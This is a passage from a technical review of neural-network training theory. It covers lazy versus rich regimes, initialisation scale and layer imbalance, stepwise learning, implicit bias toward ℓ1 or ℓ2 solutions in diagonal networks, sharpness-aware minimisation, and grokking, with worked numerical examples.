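| 0.01 | 0.01 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.24 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 10 | 10.20 | 10.05 |

With a small imbalance, the kernel grows a hundredfold or more and ends up twice as large along the stronger direction as along the weaker one. With λ = 10, the kernel hardly changes, so training is lazy even though the network's output starts at zero, and the network learns the two directions at nearly the same speed.

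*From Lazy to Rich* (Dominé, Anguita and colleagues, 2024) solves the matrix version exactly when the inputs are whitened, the hidden layer is as wide as the smaller of the input and output, and the imbalance λ is the same in every hidden direction. The rates in the solution are √(σ² + λ²/4), half the final kernel value above. The paper also shows that LeCun initialisation, a standard way of drawing random weights, approaches this equal imbalance as a network gets wider.

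The sign of the imbalance matters as well as its size. Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, solve a linear network with one hidden neuron, f(x) = a·(w · x), where w is now a vector of input weights and a the single output weight. Let the target coefficient vector have length 1, and let w start at 45° to it. These three starts all give the same initial function, with a coefficient vector of length 0.01:

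- **Larger output weight** (a = 10, w of length 0.001). The kernel is almost exactly 100 in every input direction. The network follows the path of plain linear regression and is within 1% of the target at about t = 0.05. Training is lazy.
- **Balanced** (a = 0.1, w of length 0.1). First w turns towards the target, then both layers grow. This takes about 5 units of time, and training is rich.
- **Larger input weights** (a = 0.001, w of length 10). At first the network can change its output only along the current direction of w. It fits that part of the target by about t = 0.05, which halves the loss. Then w has to turn, and reaching 99% of the squared alignment takes until about t = 230.

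Gradient descent needs a step size below about 0.02 in both unbalanced cases. At half that limit, the slow turn in the last case takes about 23,000 steps. Kunin and colleagues call this a delayed rich regime. They find that in linear networks, fast feature learning happens only from balanced initializations.

The sign of the imbalance that leads to lazy training depends on the network's shape. If the hidden layer is narrower than the input or the output, a network that narrows from input to output is lazy when its output weights are much larger than its input weights, and one that widens is lazy when its input weights are much larger. In both cases, the opposite imbalance gives a delayed rich regime. If the hidden layer is at least as wide as both the input and the output, a large imbalance of either sign makes training lazy.

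In the balanced case, the kernel changes shape while w rotates and the loss is flat. Once the loss starts to fall, the kernel only grows in scale, which doesn't affect kernel alignment.

#### Non-linear networks can learn features faster from an unbalanced start

In a ReLU network, each neuron is active on only half of the input space, and its input weights w determine which half. A neuron with output weight a = 10 and input weights of length 0.001 can turn completely while its weights move by only about 0.1. This turn barely changes the kernel of a linear network, because the large term a² is the same in every direction. In a ReLU network, it changes which examples activate the neuron, and therefore the kernel. The network's features change quickly even though its weights move little.

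Kunin and colleagues trained wide two-layer ReLU networks on data from a narrow teacher network, varying the overall scale of the starting function and the imbalance between the layers. When the scale was small and the output weights were larger, the neurons lined up with the teacher's directions and the networks had the lowest test loss. At the same scale with larger input weights, the neurons didn't line up. The researchers found a similar effect in convolutional networks trained to classify images. The first layer's filters had a stronger tendency to become edge detectors when that layer learned faster, and a weaker one when it learned slower.

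The rule that balanced networks are the rich ones holds for linear networks but not for non-linear ones. The conservation law behind the analysis is also exact only for gradient flow. Finite steps and random batches break it, and Kunin and colleagues list this as a limitation of their theory.

### From linear to non-linear networks

Weights also turn first and grow later in networks with non-linear neurons. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) describes training from small weights as an algorithm with two alternating steps, in which neurons are either dormant, with weights close to zero, or active.

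1. Each dormant neuron turns, independently of the others, towards the direction in which its output correlates best with the error that the active neurons leave. The paper calls this correlation the neuron's utility. The loss stays flat.
2. The first dormant neuron to reach a size of order one becomes active. All active neurons then minimise the loss together, and the loss drops.

The time a neuron's weights take to grow depends on how its output scales with them. In a two-layer linear network, the output grows with the square of the weights. If a neuron's utility, measured for weights of length 1, is constant at 𝒰, its weights take time 2.3/𝒰 to grow from length 0.01 to length 1, and 3.5/𝒰 if they start from 0.001. For neurons whose output grows with the cube of the weights, these times are 33/𝒰 and 333/𝒰.

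The clearest non-linear case in the paper is modular addition, adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by a fixed p. The network squares the input to each neuron, and the numbers are encoded as shifted copies of a template vector. With p = 20 and a template of three waves with amplitudes 10, 5 and 2.5, the network learned the waves one at a time, largest first. A wave's utility is proportional to the cube of its amplitude, so halving the amplitude makes the estimated time before the network learns it eight times as long. In a linear transformer trained to do regression from examples in its input, the same algorithm predicts that the attention heads learn the principal components of the inputs, again largest first.

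The paper's proof that the algorithm matches gradient flow covers only diagonal linear networks, in the limit of vanishing initial weights. For fully connected linear networks, it conjectures that each step learns the strongest singular direction of the correlation between the inputs and the part of the outputs the network hasn't yet fitted. This would extend the stepwise picture to inputs that aren't whitened. Simulations agree well with the conjecture, even when the input covariance and the correlation matrix don't share their directions. The analysis of modular addition also assumes that whole groups of neurons become active together, whereas the algorithm activates them one at a time.

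Deeper networks are harder to analyse. Kumar and Haupt (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit*, study homogeneous networks of any depth near saddle points where some neurons' incoming and outgoing weights are all zero. They prove that if training starts close enough to such a point, it stays nearby for a long time, while the small weights remain small but converge in direction. In their experiments, gradient descent then moved to another saddle point of the same kind, where fewer neurons had zero weights. They do not prove that this move occurs, and they describe saddle-to-saddle dynamics over a whole training run as an open problem for deep networks.

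Turnbull, Ottlik and Simon (2026), in *A "feature ODE" describing the learning behavior of shallow MLPs*, propose a cruder model of shallow networks, which replaces the neurons with a list of polynomial terms and tracks one number per relevant input and one per term. They tested it on staircase functions such as z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃, in which each term builds on the previous one. Networks with one hidden layer learned this function in three stages, at roughly the predicted times. The model also predicts that, all else being equal, learning z₁z₂ takes √2 times as many training steps as learning z₁², and their experiments matched this.

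The equations aren't derived from the network by a controlled approximation, and Turnbull and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully know why the equations work. The model treats all neurons as interchangeable, and its predictions get worse on targets where individual neurons specialise strongly.

### Noise from random batches

In practice, people train networks with stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each gradient from a small random batch of examples. Corlouer and colleagues find that the resulting noise doesn't change the order of learning, though in principle it could by pushing a network out of a saddle point early. In a six-layer linear network learning five directions, stochastic gradient descent learned them in the same order as full gradient descent, strongest first, but took longer.

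They also derive an equation for the noise along each direction, assuming balanced and aligned weights and whitened Gaussian inputs. Without noise in the labels, its variance is proportional to

(σ − z)² · z^(4 − 4/L)

where L is the number of layers. The noise is small at the start, when z is near zero, and vanishes again once the direction is learned. It peaks at z = σ/2 in a two-layer network and at z = 0.6σ in a four-layer one. A burst of gradient noise along a direction therefore signals that the network is in the middle of learning it. In experiments with weights that were neither perfectly balanced nor perfectly aligned, the bursts still came before the directions were fully learned.

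The continuous equation is less reliable for predicting the speed of learning. In one comparison, stochastic gradient descent took about 200 units of time to learn every direction, while a simulation of the equation took about 30.

### Stepwise learning from ordinary starting weights

Nearly all of this theory assumes very small starting weights. The network's output is then negligible at first, so each neuron initially grows independently of the others. With ordinary starting weights, the neurons affect one another from the first step because they all respond to the same error.

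Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models Beyond Small Initialization*, prove that learning can still happen in steps. Their target is a sum of r functions of the input, each of which depends on the input along a single direction. The r directions are at right angles to one another, and r is much smaller than the input dimension d. Each neuron starts with weights of length about 1. The network learns the target in three stages:

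| What the network learns | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| The average value of the target | 1/r |
| The r-dimensional subspace that contains the directions | 1 |
| The individual directions | r |

The times leave out logarithmic factors. With r = 20, the last stage takes about 400 times as long as the first.

The mechanism differs from silent alignment, in which the weights start small and a useful neuron can grow without others shrinking. Here, the total squared size of the weights is nearly fixed once the network has fitted the average, so some weights can grow only if others shrink. In the second stage, weight moves from irrelevant input directions into the subspace. In the third, it moves from neurons that point between the target directions to neurons that line up with one of them.

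The guarantee covers only Gaussian inputs, neurons with a symmetric response (such as the absolute value), and a slightly modified gradient flow with weight decay. It also requires at least d³ neurons, which is a million when d = 100. Zhou and colleagues' simulation used plain gradient descent with d = 100, r = 20 and only 250 neurons, and the three stages were clearly visible. The theorem's conditions therefore look much stricter than necessary for the stages to appear, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge.

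This result is some evidence that stepwise learning isn't limited to networks with tiny weights. But here the network learns the parts of the target in order of complexity, from its average to its fine structure, rather than simply in order of each direction's correlation, as in the linear network.

### An optimiser that learns weak features first

The strongest-first order of learning depends on gradient descent as well as on the network. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a variant of gradient descent designed to find flat regions of the loss. At each step, it moves the weights a distance R in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights.

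Moon, Si and Yun (2026), in *Minor First, Major Last*, analyse SAM in a two-layer diagonal linear network trained with the logistic loss on a single example. The example has features of size μ₁ < μ₂ < …, and every weight starts at the same positive value. Apart from a factor common to all features, which changes only the speed, the coefficient of feature j grows at the relative rate

2μ_j (1 − Rμ_j/N)

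where N is proportional to the length of the gradient and increases with the weights. Gradient descent is the case R = 0, in which the largest feature always grows fastest. With R > 0, the bracket penalises large features, and the penalty is severe when the weights are small.

With features 1 and 2 and N = 2.5R, the rates are 1.2 and 0.8, so the weak feature grows faster. N rises as the weights grow, and at N = 6R the rates are 1.7 and 2.7, so the strong feature now grows faster. Moon and colleagues ran the same equations with features of size 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, R = 1 and all weights starting at 0.4. The largest coefficient belonged first to feature 4, then to each of the others in turn, and finally to feature 8. The training loss in such runs has an early plateau while the weak features grow, so a curve that looks like ordinary stepwise learning can come from a network that learned the features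 in the opposite order.

If the starting weights are too small, SAM shrinks all the coefficients to zero and never fits the example. If they are large enough, the strongest feature leads from the beginning.

The proofs about the order are for one training example. In experiments with several examples and deeper diagonal networks, the weak features also came first. Image classifiers trained on MNIST with SAM relied more on faint background pixels than those trained with gradient descent.

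SAM's reversal is temporary. If the loss goes to zero and the coefficients settle into a fixed direction, that direction is the same as for gradient descent. For a single example, this means relying only on its largest feature. A run stopped early can therefore depend mostly on weak features, even though it would end up depending on the strongest one if continued for long enough.

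## When the two regimes reach the same solution and when they do not

As George and colleagues state, the two versions of their quadratic model end at the same coefficients and differ only in how fast they learn each direction. In general, lazy and rich training reach the same solution only under special conditions.

### Shared endpoints

In the simplest case, the two regimes reach the same solution because only one function fits the training data. For example, suppose the model is f = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ and the training examples are x = (1, 2) with label 2 and x = (1, 0) with label 0.5. Only β = (0.5, 0.75) fits both. The model may compute β from any number of weights, and the final weights may differ between the regimes, but if both reach zero loss they compute the same function. This condition rarely holds for non-linear networks, because the examples fix the outputs only at the training inputs.

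Without the second example, every β on the line β₁ + 2β₂ = 2 fits, including (2, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.8). The quadratic model still reaches the same point in both regimes, but for a different reason. It has one weight for each singular direction of the training inputs. These are v₁ = (1, 2)/√5, along the example, and v₂ = (2, −1)/√5, at right angles to it. The input has no component along v₂, so training leaves the coefficient along v₂ unchanged in both regimes. Along v₁, only one value fits. From a tiny start, both regimes therefore end at about (0.4, 0.8).

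This argument holds only for a parameterisation built from the dataset. Adding an example generally changes the singular directions, so a network whose weights were tied to the old directions would lose the property.

The two regimes can also reach the same solution in a less artificial case, the fully connected linear network. In *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape*, Azulay, Moroshko and colleagues (2021) prove that a two-layer network f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ(wᵢ · x), trained from vanishingly small weights, reaches the β that fits the data with the smallest ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of squared coefficients. Each wᵢ moves only along the training inputs, so the part of it at right angles to them stays negligible. In the limit, β is therefore a linear combination of the training inputs, and the only such β that fits the data is the one with the smallest ℓ2 norm. For the single example,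 this is again (0.4, 0.8). Lazy training reaches the same β if the output starts at zero and the starting kernel treats all input directions alike, as it nearly does in a wide network with random weights. When the weights start vanishingly small, however, the kernel changes enormously during training. Azulay and colleagues call this case "Anti-NTK" because "rich" usually implies a solution that no fixed kernel would give.

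The agreement holds only in the limit. For one hidden neuron with balanced layers and starting coefficients β₀, Azulay and colleagues show that training minimises

‖β‖^(3/2) − (3/2) ‖β₀‖^(−1/2) (β₀ · β)

over all β that fit. From β₀ = (0.1, 0), the neuron ends at (0.64, 0.68), while plain linear regression from the same point ends at (0.48, 0.76). From β₀ = (0.0001, 0), the neuron ends at (0.41, 0.80).

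### A network with many solutions

To see the general case, Woodworth and colleagues attach the weights to the input coordinates instead of the singular directions. Their diagonal network computes f(x) = β · x with

β_i = w₊,ᵢ² − w₋,ᵢ²

All the weights start at σ₀, so the two squares cancel and the initial output is zero. The initial tangent kernel is 8σ₀²(x · x′), a multiple of the linear regression kernel, so lazy training ends at the solution with the smallest ℓ2 norm.

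Here are the endpoints for the single example x = (1, 2), y = 2:

| Starting scale σ₀ | β₁ | β₂ | \|β₁\| + \|β₂\| |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.400 | 0.800 | 1.200 |
| 1 | 0.394 | 0.803 | 1.197 |
| 0.3 | 0.253 | 0.873 | 1.127 |
| 0.1 | 0.097 | 0.952 | 1.048 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.995 | 1.005 |

When the initial scale σ₀ is large, the network ends at (0.4, 0.8), and as σ₀ shrinks the endpoint approaches (0, 1). Of all the solutions, (0, 1) has the smallest ℓ1 norm (the sum of absolute values). Solutions with a small ℓ1 norm tend to be sparse, meaning that many of their coefficients are zero.

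Woodworth and colleagues prove that if gradient flow reaches zero loss, its endpoint is the fitting β that minimises

Q(β) = σ₀² Σᵢ q(βᵢ/σ₀²), where q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z/2)

Nobody adds Q to the loss. It is a description of which solution training picks, and it holds for every σ₀. Its two limits explain the table:

- If σ₀ is large, every βᵢ/σ₀² is close to zero, where q(z) ≈ z²/4. Q is then proportional to the sum of squared coefficients.
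- If σ₀ is tiny, the arguments are huge, and q(z) grows like |z|·ln|z|. Q is then approximately ln(1/σ₀²) times the ℓ1 norm.

No fixed kernel produces an ℓ1 preference, so lazy training can't reproduce the network's behaviour in the small-σ₀ limit. Between the limits, Q behaves roughly like an ℓp norm with p between 1 and 2. *Closed-form ℓr norm scaling with data for overparameterized linear regression* (Zhang and Louis, 2025) converts each starting scale into an effective p. In its experiments, the norms of trained diagonal networks changed with the number of examples as its theory predicts for solutions with the smallest ℓp norm.

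In plain linear regression and in linearised models, training goes to the weights nearest their starting values that fit the data. This doesn't hold in general for the diagonal network. Woodworth and colleagues compute the penalty it would imply there and find that it has the same two limits as Q but differs from Q.

The result is for the squared loss. In classification the bias keeps changing for as long as training continues, as the next section describes.

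### How the order of growth produces the endpoint

The gradient in w₊,ᵢ is proportional to w₊,ᵢ itself, so these weights grow or shrink exponentially. For a single example, solving the equations gives

βᵢ(t) = 2σ₀² · sinh(xᵢ ν(t))

where ν(t) is four times the residual y − β · x added up over time. (With n examples there is one ν for each, and xᵢν becomes a sum.) ν rises from zero and stops once the example is fitted. Since sinh(z) is close to z for small z and close to eᶻ/2 for large z, the size of σ₀ decides which part of the curve training uses.

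When σ₀ = 10, ν only has to reach 0.002. The sinh function is nearly linear over that range, so the two coefficients grow in the same 1 : 2 ratio as the inputs throughout training and end at about (0.4, 0.8).

With σ₀ = 0.01, ν has to reach 4.6, and the coefficients grow exponentially, the second at twice the rate of the first:

| ν | β₁ | β₂ | Output (target 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0007 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
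| 4 | 0.005 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 4.6 | 0.010 | 0.995 | 2.00 |

When the stronger coordinate has fitted the example, the weaker one is still near zero, and it stops growing because no residual remains. In general, β₂ ends near 1, so e^ν is about 1/σ₀ and β₁ ends at about σ₀² · e^ν = σ₀. In this run, the tangent kernel at the example grows from 0.004 to 16.

In the quadratic model, each direction fits its own part of the labels. Here both coordinates can fit the same label, and whichever grows first leaves nothing for the other to fit. If the only example were x = (0, 2), the first coordinate would stay at its initial value and the two regimes would again reach the same solution.

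We can also derive Q from the formula, which inverts to arcsinh(βᵢ/2σ₀²) = xᵢν. Where Q is smallest among the fitting solutions, its slopes must be proportional to x, since otherwise moving along the line of solutions would lower Q. A penalty with slopes arcsinh(βᵢ/2σ₀²) meets this condition at the endpoint of training, and integrating those slopes gives Q.

#### The path as a whole

*Diagonal Linear Networks and the Lasso Regularization Path* (Berthier, 2025) connects the whole training path to the lasso, which minimises the squared loss plus a multiple of the ℓ1 norm. The result uses a rescaled time s = 2t/ln(1/ε), where ε is the initial size of the coefficients. Berthier proves that as ε goes to zero, the average of β over the run up to time s minimises the lasso objective with penalty strength 1/s. A longer run therefore corresponds to a weaker penalty, and in the limit of a long run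 the average approaches the solution with the smallest ℓ1 norm among those that minimise the squared loss.

In the example, β₂ stays at zero until s = ¼ and then jumps to 1, so its average up to any later s is 1 − 1/(4s). This average equals the value of β₂ in the lasso solution with penalty 1/s, where β₁ = 0.

The match is exact only if the lasso coefficients, multiplied by s, change monotonically as s grows. Berthier found that this held in 76% of random problems with four features and three examples. In the cases he plotted where it did not hold, the averaged path's lasso objective was still within about 4% of the minimum.

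When the initialisation is not vanishingly small, the evidence is numerical. Kur, Rugina and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation*, compared diagonal networks stopped early with regression that uses Q as an explicit penalty. The two performed almost identically when the penalty strength was tuned to the stopping time.

### Why the ℓ1 end is harder to reach

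Woodworth and colleagues show that a polynomially large initialisation scale σ₀ is enough to get close to the smallest ℓ2 norm, while getting close to the smallest ℓ1 norm can require an exponentially small σ₀.

This follows from the approximations of q. For large σ₀, replacing Q by a sum of squares gives a relative error of about βᵢ²/(48σ₀⁴), so doubling σ₀ divides the error by 16. For small σ₀, the first correction to the ℓ1 norm is a sum of terms |βᵢ|(ln|βᵢ| − 1), divided by ln(1/σ₀²). Halving this correction requires squaring σ₀, so two halvings take σ₀ from 0.01 to 0.0001 and then to 0.00000001.

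This hardly mattered in the example, because the competing solutions have very different ℓ1 norms: 1 for (0, 1) and 2 for (2, 0). It matters much more when two features are almost equally useful. With x = (1, 1.1) and y = 1.1, the solution with the smallest ℓ1 norm is again (0, 1), but the two coefficients now grow at rates that differ by only 10%, and β₁ ends at about σ₀^0.18 when σ₀ is tiny. At σ₀ = 0.01, the network ends at (0.32, 0.71), which is not close to sparse. Bringing β₁ down to 0.01 requires σ₀ of about 10⁻¹¹.

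Woodworth and colleagues' bounds are much stricter than the first example requires. They guarantee a squared ℓ2 norm within 1% of the smallest when σ₀ ≥ 19, although σ₀ = 1 is enough. They guarantee the same for the ℓ1 norm when σ₀ is below about 10⁻⁸⁷, although σ₀ = 0.02 is enough. But a separate lemma shows that if Q is to match the ℓ1 norm for all vectors at once, σ₀ must be at most d^(−c/δ) for some constant c, where d is the number of features and δ is the allowed relative error. Some problems therefore do need an extremely small σ₀. Woodworth and colleagues suggest that this is why people have found it hard to demonstrate the rich limit in matrix factorisation experiments.

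If β_i = w₊,ᵢᴰ − w₋,ᵢᴰ with D of 3 or more, the limits at large and small σ₀ are the same as for D = 2, but a polynomially small σ₀ is enough to get close to the ℓ1 solution. With x = (1, 1.1), β₁ falls to 0.01 at σ₀ ≈ 0.024 for D = 3, compared with 10⁻¹¹ for D = 2. This is because small weights grow faster than exponentially in deeper networks, which is also why those networks learned their directions in clearer steps.

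Surprisingly, the limit doesn't depend on depth. Explicit weight decay on the same network would favour a small ℓp norm with p = 2/D, and so sparser solutions as the depth D increases. Implicit bias and weight decay therefore favour the same solutions at D = 2 but different ones at greater depths.

### The shape of the starting weights

So far all the weights have started at the same size. Their relative sizes, which Woodworth and colleagues call the shape of the initialisation, strongly affect the solution that lazy training reaches. If the weights of coordinate i start at σ₀cᵢ, then for large σ₀ the penalty becomes a weighted sum of squares, Σᵢ βᵢ²/(4σ₀²cᵢ²), so a coordinate whose weights start larger adds less to the penalty for the same βᵢ.

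If the weights of coordinate 1 in the first example start twice as large as those of coordinate 2, the lazy endpoint moves from (0.4, 0.8) to (1, 0.5). The rich endpoint barely changes. At σ₀ = 0.01 it is (0.04, 0.98), and it still tends to (0, 1) as σ₀ shrinks. This is because larger initial weights only multiply a coefficient by a constant, and the ratio between two coefficients growing exponentially at different rates eventually exceeds any constant.

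#### Unequal layers

In a network with two separate layers, β_i = u₊,ᵢv₊,ᵢ − u₋,ᵢv₋,ᵢ, the two layers can also start at different sizes. Azulay and colleagues show that the endpoint again minimises a penalty of the same form, in which u² + v² at the start takes the place of 2σ₀². The product uv does not decide the regime by itself. Compare two starts in the first example:

- u = v = 0.01 for every coordinate gives u² + v² = 0.0002, and the network ends at (0.01, 0.995).
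- u = 10 and v = 0.00001 has the same product, but u² + v² = 100, and the network ends at (0.4, 0.8).

This is the imbalance effect from the previous section, applied to the solution that training reaches. A vanishing product guarantees nothing about that solution unless the layers also stay reasonably balanced. Azulay and colleagues take this as support for the roughly balanced starting weights common in practice.

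### What a vanishing start does in other models

The claim that shape doesn't matter in the rich limit turns out to depend on the network. Zhao and colleagues prove that for diagonal networks with three or more layers and generic starting weights, the vanishing-start limit minimises a modified ℓ1 norm,

Σᵢ (tᵢ⁺ βᵢ⁺ + tᵢ⁻ βᵢ⁻)

where βᵢ⁺ and βᵢ⁻ are the positive and negative parts of βᵢ. The prices tᵢ⁺ and tᵢ⁻ are the distances that the feature's weights must cover before the feature becomes active in either direction. A feature that is quick to grow is therefore also cheap in the final solution.

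In the first example, the penalty is t₂⁺ for using only coordinate 2 and 2t₁⁺ for using only coordinate 1, where the coefficient has to be 2. Doubling the starting weights of a three-layer network halves the distances. So if coordinate 1 starts more than twice as large as coordinate 2, with the same pattern across the layers, the limit is (2, 0) instead of (0, 1). This holds however small the overall scale is.

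Zhao and colleagues give a case with four features and two examples. The ordinary ℓ1 norm selects the third and fourth features, with coefficients 1.43 and −0.20. Halving the penalty on the first feature makes the solution use the first and fourth, with coefficients 1.0 and −0.71. Both solutions are sparse, but they would give different predictions on new inputs.

#### ReLU networks

Until 2026, proofs of this kind of feature-by-feature growth covered mainly linear models. Town, Lewis and colleagues (2026) prove it in *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* for two-layer ReLU networks with balanced starting weights and mutually orthogonal training inputs. As the scale of the starting weights approaches zero, the network jumps from saddle point to saddle point. At each jump, one neuron becomes active, fits all the examples on which it responds, and then never changes again.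 In a simulation with six neurons and 64 examples, the loss dropped at the times their algorithm had predicted without training the network.

The endpoint nearly minimises the total squared size of the weights, but usually not exactly. Suppose 64 examples all have label 1. A single neuron can fit all of them with a squared weight norm of 2√64 = 16. But when the inputs are orthogonal, a neuron that starts inactive on an example can never become active on it, and a random neuron starts active on only about half of the examples. If the first neuron fits 32 examples, the next 16 and so on, the total squared norm is about 36. Each further neuron adds less to the total than the one before, so the sum stays within a constant factor of the minimum however many examples there are.

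Town and colleagues prove such a bound for networks whose width is at least on the order of the logarithm of the number of examples. Earlier work showed that reaching the exact minimum takes a width exponential in the number of examples, because some neuron must happen to start active on all the right ones. At the smaller width, the order of growth still determines the endpoint, but it isn't the exact minimum of the norm expected from the infinitely wide case.

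#### Curves and matrices

Outside these solvable settings, the evidence that the two regimes reach different solutions comes from experiments. Woodworth and colleagues trained ReLU networks with 10,000 neurons to pass through a few data points with one-dimensional inputs. When the initial weights were small, the learned functions joined the points with straight segments, regardless of the relative scale of the two layers. When the initial weights were large, the learned functions were smooth curves resembling cubic splines, and their shape depended on that relative scale.

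They also used a product of two matrices, UVᵀ, to fill in a 10 × 10 matrix from 60 of its entries. The true matrix had rank one, so all its rows were multiples of a single row. When the starting weights were large relative to the width, training fitted the known entries and left the other 40 at their initial values. When the starting weights were small, the product came close to the true matrix. The missing entries are like the unseen directions of the quadratic model, except that here only the lazy regime leaves them unchanged.

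In the second case, the solutions had almost the smallest possible nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values), which is the matrix counterpart of the ℓ1 norm. Woodworth and colleagues prove a rule of this kind only for measurements that commute, and the measurements in matrix completion don't. Berthier notes that matrix factorisation is now known not to minimise the nuclear norm in general.

Azulay and colleagues cite a proof by Vardi and Shamir that no explicit function of the parameters describes the implicit bias of a single ReLU neuron trained with the squared loss. Azulay and colleagues' method extends to a single "leaky" ReLU neuron, which multiplies negative inputs by a small constant instead of setting them to zero, but it shows only that the endpoint of training satisfies the first-order conditions for minimising a penalty.

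## Training that starts lazy and becomes rich

With the squared loss, a model stops changing once its outputs match the labels, so a run that is still lazy at that point stays lazy. With cross-entropy, the output never stops growing, as in the earlier one-example case, so a network can leave the lazy regime long after it has classified every example correctly. The same is true of the exponential loss e^(−yf), where the label y is 1 or −1. This loss behaves like cross-entropy once the model classifies the examples correctly by a wide margin.

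### Starting scale against training loss

The diagonal network of the previous section shows how this happens. Take the single example x = (1, 2) with label 1, and start all the weights at σ₀. The coefficients again follow βᵢ = 2σ₀² · sinh(xᵢν), but ν now grows without limit because the loss that drives it never reaches zero. A classifier's decisions depend only on the direction of β, and here

β₁/β₂ = 1/(2 cosh ν)

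The ratio starts at 0.5, the direction of the ℓ2 solution, where lazy training would stay. It tends to 0, the direction of the ℓ1 solution. How far it has moved depends on the training loss and on σ₀:

| Starting scale σ₀ | Loss when β₁/β₂ reaches 0.4 | Loss when β₁/β₂ reaches 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 10⁻⁸⁹ |
| 10 | 10⁻³⁹¹ | 10⁻⁸⁹³⁶ |

Every initialisation eventually leads to the ℓ1 direction, but from σ₀ = 10 the ratio is still above 0.4 at the smallest loss that double-precision arithmetic can represent.

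For a given ratio, ln(1/loss) is proportional to σ₀². *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues, 2020) proves more generally that, for diagonal networks with D layers, the boundary of the lazy regime lies where ln(1/loss) is proportional to σ₀ᴰ. For large σ₀, a run that stops well before this boundary ends at the ℓ2 solution, and one that continues well past it ends at the ℓ1 solution. In between, the solution minimises the penalty Q from the previous section, with σ₀ᴰ/ln(1/loss) in place of σ₀².

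The results at and beyond the boundary assume that the examples closest to the decision boundary stay the same late in training. When this fails, the path can lead to a different solution. In simulations of three-layer networks, those with large starting weights first approached the ℓ2 solution and then turned towards one with a small ℓp norm (p = 2/3), which explicit weight decay would also favour.

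This is consistent with Chizat and colleagues' theorem that a large enough scale makes training lazy, because for the exponential loss the theorem covers only a fixed length of training. Training is lazy if the scale goes to infinity before the training time does, and rich if the training time goes to infinity first.

The losses needed to reach the rich limit are extremely small. On a dataset of three points, Moroshko and colleagues calculate that a two-layer network starting at σ₀ = 100 leaves the ℓ2 solution only at a loss of about 10⁻⁸⁷⁰⁰. Even from σ₀ = 1, it gets close to the ℓ1 solution only at about 10⁻⁴³⁴. Smaller starting weights and more layers make the limit easier to reach. At reasonable scales and losses, the solutions resembled neither the ℓ1 nor the ℓ2 solution, so a classifier's eventual bias is a poor guide to the solution a practical run reaches.

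### Grokking as a late change of regime

In grokking, a network fits its training data early but generalises only much later. Power and colleagues discovered it in 2022 in networks trained on small algorithmic tasks such as modular arithmetic. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) propose in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* that such a network first fits the training data roughly as its linearised version would, and learns useful features only afterwards.

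They study a regression problem small enough to analyse. The inputs are Gaussian vectors with d entries of variance 1/d, and the network and its target are

f(x) = (α/N) Σᵢ φ(wᵢ · x), with φ(h) = h + (ε/2)h², and y = ½(β* · x)²

Training changes only the input weights wᵢ of the N neurons, using plain gradient descent without weight decay. The target is a purely quadratic function of the projection of x onto a single direction β*.

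Kumar and colleagues vary the output multiplier α, dividing the learning rate by α² as usual, and a parameter ε that sets how well the starting kernel suits the target. That kernel has eigenvalue 1/d for linear functions of the input and 2ε²/d² for quadratic ones. (They print 2ε/d², but their kernel formula contains ε².) With d = 100 and ε = 0.5, a lazy network learns linear functions 200 times faster than quadratic ones, and linear functions are useless for predicting this target on new inputs.

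The test loss splits into three parts: an error in the overall size of the weights, an error in their alignment with β*, and the strength of the linear part of the output. In a run that grokked, the test loss first rose because the network fit the training labels with linear functions. After 1,000 to 2,000 steps, the weights began to align with β*, and the test loss fell.

Kumar and colleagues found that:

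- Raising α lengthened the delay, and a small enough α removed it. In the limit of large α, the network never left the lazy regime and its final test loss was poor.
- Lowering ε also lengthened the delay. Surprisingly, it led to a lower final test loss, because worse starting features forced the network to learn better ones.
- The number of examples had to be in a middle range. A fixed kernel needs on the order of d² examples to learn a quadratic target, while a network that learns features can manage with roughly d. With too few examples the network never generalised, and with very many the training and test losses fell together.

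Another experiment kept α fixed and used eigenvectors of the starting kernel as the labels. With the eigenvector of the largest eigenvalue, the network generalised immediately. With the 70th eigenvector it grokked, and with the 100th it never generalised.

The size of the weights grew during these runs, which rules out theories in which grokking always requires weight decay or shrinking weights. Kumar and colleagues argue that large starting weights seemed important in earlier work because they make training lazy. They also eliminated grokking by lowering α alone in an MNIST classifier and in a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition, though later work has weakened both examples.

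### Grokking without features to learn

Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) prove in *To Grok Grokking* that grokking can occur without a change of regime. Their model is ridge regression on fixed features, which is linear in its parameters and so is always lazy.

The proof depends on having more weights than examples. Gradients of the training loss change the weights only along directions that the training inputs span. Only weight decay shrinks the components of the weights in the other directions, multiplying them by 1 − ηω at each step, where η is the learning rate and ω is the strength of the decay. Until these components shrink, their random initial values spoil the predictions on new inputs.

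With 100 examples, 1,000 Gaussian features, η = 1 and ω = 0.0001, the default settings in their experiments, the training error falls to 1% in about 500 steps even along its slowest direction. The part of the test error that comes from the 900 unconstrained directions takes about 23,000 steps to fall to 1%. Halving ω doubles the second time and hardly affects the first, so reducing ω can make the delay arbitrarily long.

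This refutes the idea that a delayed improvement in test error is evidence of feature learning, but not Kumar and colleagues' explanation of their own runs, which had no weight decay. In the limit of large α, their network is also a linear model, and it never reached a good test loss, so generalising in that problem did require leaving the lazy regime.

Not all linear models with weight decay grok. *Structured Features Overfit Where Random Features Grok* (2026) reports that when features are structured rather than random, adding more of them can make test accuracy fall to near chance, with no delayed recovery.

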